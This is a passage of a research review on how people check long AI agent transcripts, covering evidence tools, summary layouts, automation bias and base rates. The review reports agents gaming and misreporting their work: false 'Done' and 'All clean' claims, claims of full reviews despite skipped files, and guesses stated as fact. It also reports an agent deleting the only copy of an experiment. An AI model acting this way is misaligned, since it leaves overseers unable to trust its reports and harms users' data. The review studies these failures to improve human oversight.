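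The runs averaged 12.26 steps, and 3.09 of those (25%) were evidence steps. Agents visited an average of 5.18 pages per run, of which 2.20 contained evidence. A reviewer who read four random steps of a typical run would see about one of its three evidence steps.

HANSEL, Zhang and colleagues' system, uses a language model to read the transcript and try to find the pages the answer is based on. It then opens each one as a live web page, restores the agent's filters, search terms and scroll position, and highlights the relevant parts in red. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong town, the reviewer can see the town in the search box and change it.

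HANSEL found 86% of the pages the researchers had labelled as evidence, and 80% of the pages it selected were on their list. Some of its highlights were invalid, partly because the model occasionally treated its own reasoning as text on the page.

Fourteen participants then each checked eight agent answers, four of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for half the tasks and used a baseline that showed the agent's answer with links to its sources for the other half. Both also included the step-by-step transcript. Participants had five minutes per task to accept the agent's answer or submit a corrected one.

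| Measure | Baseline | HANSEL | Trials included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 167.7 s | 130.4 s | 88 with a correct final answer |
| Perceived effort, out of 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 | The same 88 |
| Correct final answers | 75.0% | 82.1% | All 112 |
| Correct when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% | 56 |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% | 56 |

HANSEL clearly saved time. The table's averages cover only trials that ended in a correct answer, which could have biased the comparison, but an analysis of all 112 trials gave almost the same estimated saving (45 seconds, compared with 43). Participants also reported less effort, though the researchers give that result only for correct answers.

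The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = .29). When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the baseline. These figures may understate how often participants noticed errors, because a participant who noticed one but couldn't find the right answer counted as mistaken.

A shortlist of evidence can make a review feel more thorough than it was. Participants' confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, a much clearer increase than in their accuracy. Some used the evidence pages as a starting point for their own checks, but others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were correct.

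With the baseline, participants often repeated the agent's search in their own browser. They finished without leaving the interface in only 2 of the 42 correct trials, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL. The tasks were short enough to make this practical, and participants had good reason to check because a researcher was watching and had asked for correct answers. A user with a 200-step run might not repeat any of the agent's search. HANSEL's shortlist could help that user more, but a page missing from it would also be harder to notice.

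### Looking up facts and looking for errors

Better displays can also help people find information in longer transcripts. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested *AgentGUI*, an interface that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and shows how long each activity took. Eight people answered questions about two research runs, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard. They averaged 90 seconds per question in AgentGUI and 145 in the dashboard, with accuracy of 93% and 80% respectively.

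One participant scored only 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%, so the gain in accuracy depends heavily on one person. The time saving was statistically significant overall (p = .023), but was clearest for questions about the run's timing and the files it produced.

The questions asked for particular facts about the run, and the quiz included guidance on where to look. None asked participants to find an error that nobody had pointed out. Participants therefore knew what to search for, knew that it existed and could stop once they found it. A reviewer doesn't know what the error looks like or whether there is one, so finding nothing after ten minutes could mean that the run is sound or that the reviewer looked in the wrong place.

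In terms of the 200-step example, the guidance made participants much more likely to reach the right part of the transcript. The experiment is good evidence that layout affects how quickly people find information, but it didn't measure the share of errors they catch.

### What a careful reader could find

Helping people search transcripts is of little use unless the transcripts contain signs of error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such signs in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Claude, an AI model, read each transcript in full and recorded where the error began, when the failure became visible and whether anything in between contradicted the error.

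In 72% of the runs, contradicting evidence appeared in the transcript before the failure did. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. In one case, a verification agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. A human reader who stopped at the word "simulated" could have caught the error.

Such evidence was more common in longer runs. It appeared in 90% of runs from a system with a median of 33 steps per run, and in 64% of runs from a system with a median of 9. Longer runs may therefore contain more clues as well as more irrelevant material, although the two systems also tended to fail in different ways.

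These figures warrant some caution. Claude was working with the information that every run had failed, which a reviewer wouldn't have, and Wang and colleagues don't report checking how often people would agree with its records. In 88 of the runs, people had labeled the step that decided the failure, and Claude's starting point was within one step of it in 59% of them. The team also left out seven transcripts longer than 200,000 characters because it believed that neither people nor models read those in one pass.

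Reviewers might still have been able to catch the errors in the remaining 28% of runs. In the aquarium run, nothing contradicts the estimate, but a reader can still notice that nothing supports it. This is harder than noticing a contradiction, because the reader has to know that the rest of the transcript contains no support either.

Errors also tended to begin early, at a median of 18% of the way through the runs with human labels. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 coding-agent runs by hand for *Failure as a Process*. They likewise found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

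A reviewer with little time might catch more errors by reading the early steps than by sampling steps at random. If half of all errors began in the first 18% of a 200-step run, reading the first 36 steps would catch 35% of the total at the same 70% recognition rate, compared with 21% for 60 random steps. The advantage would shrink if early errors were harder to recognise, which is plausible because a wrong assumption may look reasonable until a later result contradicts it.

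The end of a run is often a poor place to look for errors, though many users start with the final result. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

The team used these runs to build Traverse, a dataset for testing whether a judge can find an agent's first mistake. The paper gives run lengths of 20 to 200 steps, although the science runs averaged only 10. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. So people who examine a long run step by step can often agree on where it went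 wrong, which suggests that reviewers can recognise the mistakes when they reach them.

About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually. Mistakes also came in clusters. In software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step, but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. At those rates, a streak of wrong steps would last about two steps on average. Two visible faults instead of one would raise the catch rate in the 200-step example from 21% to 38%.

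Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, so a reviewer who rejected every such run would raise many false alarms. But a correct result can still hide serious harm. In one run that passed its test, an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment. Rahman, Kim and colleagues report that a search for telltale text patterns missed 77% of such unsafe actions, so a reviewer can't rely on keywords to find them.

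### The price of reading everything

Annotators can be thorough because reading transcripts is their job. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) reports that three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours locating the decisive errors in the collection that supplied most of Wang and colleagues' runs. They were still unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They had to visit the websites themselves to decide whether an agent had overlooked a fact or the fact wasn't available.

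The failed search runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. In ordinary English, that would be nearly 50,000 words, or more than three hours of reading. The researchers considered reading every run from start to finish "prohibitively slow" and had an AI model suggest where the errors might be before people checked.

Annotators also get help that a user doesn't. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two experts labeled each step of 1,000 mostly short runs and agreed on 89.1% of the labels. But a pilot had shown that people were less consistent on complex tasks, so the researchers gave the experts official solutions and labels from three AI models for those tasks. High agreement under these conditions shows that the errors can be found, but a user with five minutes might still miss them.

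### Rare errors with large effects

Partial reading works best when errors are frequent, because even a small sample will probably contain one. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on repeated editing of documents from 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, and found that errors were infrequent.

The researchers asked a model to make a change, such as splitting a ledger into one file per spending category, and then asked it to reverse the change. Doing both correctly restores the original document, so the method doesn't need an answer key. They chained ten round trips, making 20 edits, and used a program for each field to compare the content with the original.

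The best models of early 2026 had damaged about 25% of the content on average by the end. About 80% of the loss came from a few round trips that each lost at least ten percentage points, while others left the document almost intact. These models also tended to alter content rather than delete it. A recipe that lists 800 g of butter instead of 200 g still has the right number of ingredients and looks complete.

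Early checks would therefore reassure people too much. With GPT-5.4, 13.9% of workflows had a severe loss after two edits, and 55.2% had one after 20. About three quarters of the workflows with a severe loss by the 20th edit would have passed a check after the second.

This test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how often people catch these errors. A reviewer could also find damage by comparing the final document with the original, without locating the edit that caused it. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the errors "sparse but consequential" but describes the benchmark as a stress test. It adds that commercial systems can include checks between edits. Python code lost less than 1% on average. Newer models probably do less damage overall, but the stronger models in the experiment improved mainly because their severe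 failures came later and less often, and rarer failures are harder to find by sampling.

### Errors that leave no trace

Even a reviewer who read every step would miss some errors, such as an out-of-date price that the agent copied correctly from a website. An agent can also go wrong in reasoning it never writes down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a recent model, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the problems earlier models could solve this way. In the aquarium run, such a model might go straight from the ticket page to a total of $80 without ever writing the word "estimate".

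### Length on its own

No published experiment appears to have changed only the length of an agent's transcript and measured how often people caught the same error. Studies of the size of code changes offer indirect evidence, and the experiments on longer explanations used texts of at most about 150 words.

Comparing naturally long runs with short ones can't settle whether length itself makes reviewers miss errors, because failing agents often keep trying. In one set of web research tasks in Fan and colleagues' data, failed runs averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0. Long runs may also involve harder tasks, with errors that are hard to recognise in a transcript of any length. If reviewers caught fewer errors in long runs, the cause could be either the amount of text they had to search or the difficulty of the task. Reviewers could also treat length as a warning sign and become more suspicious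 as a run goes on.

AI judges have the same difficulty, and there is more data on them. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing methods identified the critical step in 35% to 50% of short runs but in fewer than 15% of long ones. Rahman, Kim and colleagues also found that AI judges did worse on the longer software runs than on the short science runs. They say the effect also holds within each field, but their paper has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be.

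## How summaries and layouts of a transcript change what reviewers notice

Few users will read 200 steps, so agent software often shows them a shorter version, such as a summary of each stage, a diagram or a checklist. A shorter version can help the reviewer find the faulty step, or it can omit it. The most direct evidence comes from three studies in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience with agents.

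### Watching the whole run

In the first study, participants ran three assigned tasks at once and could step in at any time. For each task, the screen showed the agent's plan, a description of every action, screenshots, a summary of each group of actions and the final answer. Participants could also watch the browser live.

One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, and six of those ten included the estimated youth price mentioned earlier. None of the three participants who noticed the estimate found the correct answer.

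The estimate was one small decision in a display that participants found wordy and repetitive. The agent also assumed that the family came from outside Washington State, although residents can get different prices. Only two participants noticed that assumption. The agent asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Reading more of the transcript wouldn't always have helped. One participant ordered garlic puffs and fries along with a pizza. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the browser showed only two. Participants also didn't always act on problems they noticed. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

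All participants used the same display, so the study can't show how much the display's wording or length contributed to these mistakes. Participants also supervised several tasks in a one-hour session, which left them little time to check each one.

### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

In the second study, participants judged finished runs as if they had just returned to the computer. The researchers made three short layouts by hand and kept the full transcript available beside them. The invented aquarium run, in which the agent estimates a child price of $20, can illustrate all three layouts.

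A flowchart would show the main actions as boxes joined by arrows, from "open the ticket page" through "find the child price" to "add up the tickets" and the result, "$80". Clicking a box would open a screenshot. A cited summary would explain in a short paragraph that two adult tickets at $30 each and one child ticket at $20 come to $80. Its underlined phrases would open screenshots.

The third layout is a list of requirements and assumptions. The requirements are things that must be true for the answer to be right, such as "includes two adults" and "uses the price for a ten-year-old", and each has a checkbox. The assumptions are choices the agent made, such as "a child ticket costs two thirds of the adult price". Only this layout has a regular place for the estimate.

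Each participant judged two wrong answers and one right answer in each layout. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages.

| Layout | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 427 s |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 294 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 542 s |

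The list looks best, but its lead over the flowchart on wrong answers is only six judgments, and that may be because its tasks were easier, since each layout had its own. One of the wrong answers shown with the list was that no gym near Tompkins Square Park in New York offers classes before 7am, which a reviewer can disprove by finding a single gym that does. One of those shown with the flowchart was a link to the wrong set of files on the dog genome, which is much harder to recognise as a mistake.

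Participants could also answer that they had too little information to decide. The researchers counted this as correct for both wrong answers in the cited summary, but for only one of the two in each of the other layouts. This made the test slightly easier with the cited summary.

Time is another possible explanation. Participants spent almost two minutes longer on wrong answers with the list than with the flowchart, and they went back to the full transcript more often (eight times with the list, four with the flowchart and two with the cited summary). Some found the list confusing because it separated the facts from the story of the run, but the confusion may have helped if it made them look at the original.

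### Why a reasonable process persuades

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But failed runs can also follow a sensible plan. In the aquarium run, the agent opened the ticket page, looked for a child price and added up the tickets, as a careful person would. It went wrong after it couldn't find the price, and a box labelled "find the child price" looks the same whether the agent found it or guessed.

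Looking at the process did help when a whole step was missing. In a task that asked for Yellowstone hikes recommended by people with children, a participant caught the error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A flowchart may therefore be good for finding gaps in a plan but poor for finding steps that the agent carried out badly.

Evidence on the screen could be just as reassuring. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the relevant information seemed to be there, and others didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim. One participant liked the list because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other layouts conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

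On average, participants liked the list layout most and the full transcript least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which layout would best help them check an answer, the full transcript came first.

### Putting the layouts together

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that kept the full transcript and added a short cited summary, highlights in the text and screenshots, and a list of requirements and assumptions. Clicking a list item took the reader to the matching step. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original layout, with about five minutes for each. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order of tasks and layouts.

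| Measure | Original layout | Combined layout |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |

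The paper gives only percentages for accuracy, but its averages for each kind of judgment are enough to work out the counts. By those counts, the catch rate was 54% with either layout, and the combined layout's small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original layout, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the combined layout, they were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence would have given a team little help in choosing which approvals to recheck.

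All of these results are uncertain. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations (Hedges' g). The effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the layout could have made people moderately worse or much better. The effect on the time taken to reject a wrong answer was −0.65, with an interval from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for people's confidence in wrong answers only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88). That comparison used 11 judgments with each layout, some of them probably from the same people.

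Still, the evidence-finding tool HANSEL produced a similar pattern of faster checks and higher confidence without a clear gain in accuracy.

Green check marks may have contributed to the confidence. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted this, and a yellow question mark meant that nobody could tell. But the researchers assigned these marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark even if the transcript wrongly stated that the agent had met it.

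A check mark normally shows that someone has checked something, but here it meant only that the agent had claimed success. A participant who took the marks as independent evidence would have counted the agent's claim twice. One participant complained that the mark made the system seem "100% confident". The researchers suggest that rows of green marks may have raised confidence, but they didn't test a version without them, and the highlights, links and summary could also have raised it.

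Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Some repeated the whole task in a browser, which may have made the difference between the two layouts look smaller than it would be in everyday use.

### How a summary loses an error

The simplest way for a summary to hide an error is to leave it out, as the final report does in the aquarium run. Readers are also poor at noticing omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people checked chains of reasoning with planted errors, and their detection rate was low when the error was an omission. One suggested reason is that readers fill in the missing premise themselves, as people do in ordinary conversation.

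Agents' reports usually mention only a small share of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested how much a reader could work out from such a report by asking a language model to reconstruct the types of action in the log. Its reconstructions scored an average of 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Reports were also only about 1.6 percentage points less complete when developers later changed or removed the agent's code than when they didn't, so a reviewer can hardly treat a thin report as a warning sign.

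A summary can also repeat a false statement. A summary of the pizza run's log would have listed three items in the cart, because the log did. A more faithful summary of the log wouldn't have helped, because the reviewer needed to see the cart itself or a summary based on it.

A report may also contain false statements because the agent describes what it planned instead of what it did. An agent that planned to edit a file and test it, but never ran the test, might still report both steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the sequence of actions implied by each report with the plan and the log. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55).

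Part of that correlation follows from the way they measured it. A report can score as closer to the plan than to the log only if the agent departed from the plan by skipping steps or doing them out of order. The comparison also used only six broad types of action, and the researchers caution that it doesn't show that reports are wrong about outcomes.

The third kind of loss occurs when a report states a guess as fact. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an app that played no sound. An earlier assessment suggested that a particular audio stream might not be receiving any sound. The final report stated that the stream "doesn't carry audio data", although no test had isolated it as the cause. Someone who read only the report would not have known that the claim still needed checking.

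These losses can occur together. In the aquarium run, "I estimate $20" becomes "$20", which omits the agent's failed search and presents its guess as a fact.

### How often reports overstate the work

Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from real sessions with coding agents against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%), and three or more in 57. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels, so the two judgments weren't independent.

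In a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong place, so the request was unfinished. Another 13% misreported what the agent had done or observed. One agent reported "All clean" after running a code checker and keeping only the lines of output that contained the word "Checked". Those lines showed that the checker had run, but not whether it had found errors. In a less serious case, an agent reported 14 items on a to-do list of 10.

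Only 7% of the 339 claims presented an unproven cause as established. That figure probably understates how often agents present guesses as facts, because the set contained only claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong. Users can often disprove a claim that the work is done by trying the software, but they are less likely to discover that an explanation was a guess, especially if the repair works.

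Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured overstatement under more controlled conditions in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents based on 12 models to review collections of documents or code, then checked the tool records to see which files the agents had opened. They counted a file as covered if a single line unique to it appeared in those records. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs.

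The researchers had also planted defects in the files. The table shows what the agents reported about their coverage and how many of the defects they missed.

| Coverage and report | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32% | 32% |
| Missed files but claimed a full review | 36% | 58% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |

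Among the runs with missing files, 53% ended with a false claim of a full review and 28% ended with no mention of the gap. Agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2% when they hadn't, so the false claims didn't cause the missed defects.

The kind of misleading report depended on the model. When files were missing, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 59% of runs and never simply left the gap out. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of runs but failed to mention the gap in 66%. A tool that checks each claim in a report against the log would therefore help much more with Claude Opus 5 than with Grok-4.6, whose reports often contained no false claim to find.

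These rates don't apply to agents' work in general, because Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem. A language model also classified the reports, though it had the measured coverage to work from. Neither this study nor the one by Yang and colleagues measured how many of the false claims a reviewer would catch.

The experiment by Palod and colleagues also included a group who read a summary of the model's reasoning. This group judged 56% of answers correctly, compared with 60% for people who read the full reasoning and 54% for people who saw only the answer. Summary readers did worse than full-reasoning readers mostly because they recognised fewer of the right answers. Both groups accepted about half of the wrong ones. The groups were small, so the differences could easily be due to chance, and reasoning about one exam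 question is much shorter than most agent transcripts.

### Changing only the formatting

No published experiment appears to have changed only the headings, bullet points or check marks in an agent transcript and counted the errors people caught. Users of Chatbot Arena slightly preferred formatted answers, but this preference doesn't show whether formatting hides mistakes. The closest tests used short answers to maths and reading questions.

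In *HoT* (2025), language models wrote answers with highlights that linked facts in the answer to the same facts in the question. A second version of each answer kept the wording but removed the highlights. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes per answer. The d' and c values below are calculated from the group averages.

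| Measure | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 72% | 55% |
| Right answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Average time | 62 s | 47 s |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Highlights made students faster, more willing to accept any answer, and somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Scores varied widely between students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But because the wording was the same in both versions, this is better evidence about the effect of appearance than any of the transcript studies.

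The paper points out that highlights could still improve overall accuracy, because models are right more often than wrong. If 90% of answers were right, these figures would give an accuracy of about 82% with highlights and 78% without. But reviewers would catch 55% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 72% without. A company that measured only speed and overall accuracy would conclude that the highlights were an improvement.

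A second experiment suggests the opposite. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check solutions to school maths problems. Students who saw ordinary text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% for those who saw one highlighted step at a time, 82.5% for those who saw a code-like version, and 85.6% for those who saw a graph of the calculation.

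Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from students being more suspicious. But students also had to identify the faulty step, and they did so 85% of the time with the graph and 66% of the time with plain text, a difference that suspicion alone can't explain.

The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the faulty step, and time, which is probably a copying mistake. The new layouts also added buttons and a summary of the problem, so the experiment changed more than formatting.

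The maths graph may have succeeded where the Magentic-UI flowchart did poorly because of what their boxes contained. The graph's boxes held the numbers, and the lines between them showed the operations, so a student could check each calculation. The flowchart showed actions, and the reader had to open a screenshot to see whether the agent had carried them out properly.

It's harder to explain why highlights helped in Zhou and colleagues' experiment but did harm in *HoT*. Zhou's students had to locate the error, and most of the solutions they saw contained one. In *HoT*, students only had to decide whether to accept an answer, and half the answers were right. Highlights may help people who are already searching for a mistake but reassure people who are deciding whether to search, though neither experiment tested this.

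Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans AI-written search results and varied features such as links while keeping the text the same. Adding reference links raised trust in the results, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Colour-coding the text by the AI's certainty lowered trust, even when some of the colours indicated high certainty.

That experiment measured people's trust, not how many errors they caught, and most of its questions concerned public policy. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, accurate sources did help people reject wrong answers, and those who opened a source did better than those who didn't. In a cited summary of an agent's run, the underlined phrases could raise every reader's trust but help mainly those who click on them.

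## Trust in a usually correct system and fading attention

A reviewer may also accept a wrong answer because the agent is usually right, in which case the wording matters much less. Psychologists found this kind of trust in gauges and warning messages decades before language models could write reports.

Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Complacency is related, and means monitoring a system less closely because it normally works. A complacent user of the aquarium agent wouldn't open the transcript, while a user with automation bias might open it, see that no page lists a child price, and accept the $80 anyway.

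### Experiments in simulated cockpits

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Some had only their gauges, which were always right. Others also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and signaled when to act. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

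In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

Complacency depends on what else people are doing. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People caught 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. But people who had only the gauges to watch did about equally well in both conditions.

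The aids in these experiments gave brief alerts or worked silently, so persuasive writing can't explain the results. The last finding suggests that a reviewer with only one transcript to read and no other task may be fairly safe from complacency, but few users of agents work that way. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

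### Long watches and rare errors

Attention also fades with time. In Mackworth's (1948) *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each later half hour.

Reading a transcript is less monotonous than watching a pointer, and the reader can take a break, so the decline may be smaller. Mackworth's task is more like spending an afternoon approving an agent's actions one by one.

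Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Some of those misses happened because people pressed the wrong key out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people who got used to answering "no" often responded too soon, and that the prevalence effect disappeared when they could correct their last answer. But Wolfe and colleagues found the effect again in simulated baggage screening, in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). People could still tell bags with and without a weapon apart about as well as before (d' stayed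 about the same), but they wanted more evidence before reporting a weapon (c rose).

### One wrong run in a hundred

A reviewer's daily experience has the same effect. Suppose reviewer A from the first section, who catches 70% of wrong runs and rejects 5% of right ones, spends ten minutes on each check.

| Per 100 runs | 20 wrong | 1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs caught | 14 | 0.7 |
| Right runs rejected | 4 | 5 |
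| Share of rejections that were justified | 78% | 12% |
| Checking time per wrong run caught | 71 minutes | 24 hours |
| Accuracy of reviewer A | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy of accepting everything unread | 80% | 99% |

When one run in a hundred is wrong, reviewer A spends three working days on checks for each error caught, and seven of every eight rejections are unnecessary. Accepting every run unread would be more accurate, so a manager who counted only correct decisions would prefer a reviewer who did that.

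Reviewers also get little practice at catching errors. If 1% of runs are wrong, a reviewer who checks five runs each workday sees a wrong one about every four weeks, and there is a 61% chance that fifty runs in a row are all correct. A reviewer who misses an error and never learns of it counts that run as another success.

A reviewer with A's discrimination who wanted to make the most correct decisions would raise c from about 0.6 to about 2.1, and would then catch only about 15% of wrong runs. That policy is sensible if approving a wrong run does no more harm than rejecting a right one. A c of zero, at which the same reviewer would catch about 86% of wrong runs, would be justified if approving a wrong run did 99 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A deleted database could easily do that much harm, though a mistake about an aquarium visit doesn't.

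Checking also takes time. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce, so a user who reads only some of it isn't necessarily complacent.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people adopt an AI's answer when they could work the problem out themselves. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered 9,593 questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem described earlier. Some could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it right on some questions and wrong on others.

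People consulted the chatbot on more than half the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Orland's article in Ars Technica, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports that across all three experiments people followed the chatbot's wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time.

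The 15-point drop measures the harm better than the 80% does, because the questions are designed to tempt people into a wrong answer, and some of those who followed the chatbot would have made a mistake without it. But the 15 points is an average that includes questions on which people never consulted the chatbot. If the chatbot made no difference on those, the drop on the rest was larger, though still less than 30 points.

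Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors. Time pressure didn't remove the effect, and neither did paying people for each correct answer and telling them whether they had been right.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own judgement without much scrutiny. They suggest that fast, fluent and authoritative answers encourage this behaviour, but they varied whether the chatbot was right, not how well it wrote. People were more likely to follow the AI if they trusted AI more or enjoyed effortful thinking less. These are correlations, so something else associated with trust could make people check less.

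### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Expertise might protect people, since experts have their own views to compare with the agent's. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this with 50 professional analysts. They used the coding agent Claude Code to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

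The analysis described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, the analysts had to choose whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and whether to count farms equally or weight them by production. A coin flip set which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation, but the analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

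In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four decisions. An analyst who ignored the agent would still agree with it half the time by chance. We would therefore expect 86% agreement if analysts followed the agent on 72% of the decisions and made the other 28% independently.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been chance. But the earlier choices shaped the result that the recommendation rested on. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the four coin flips alone, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one, though they hadn't planned that analysis. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that they also registered their main plan only after the first 17 participants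 had started.

When the researchers asked for reasons, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

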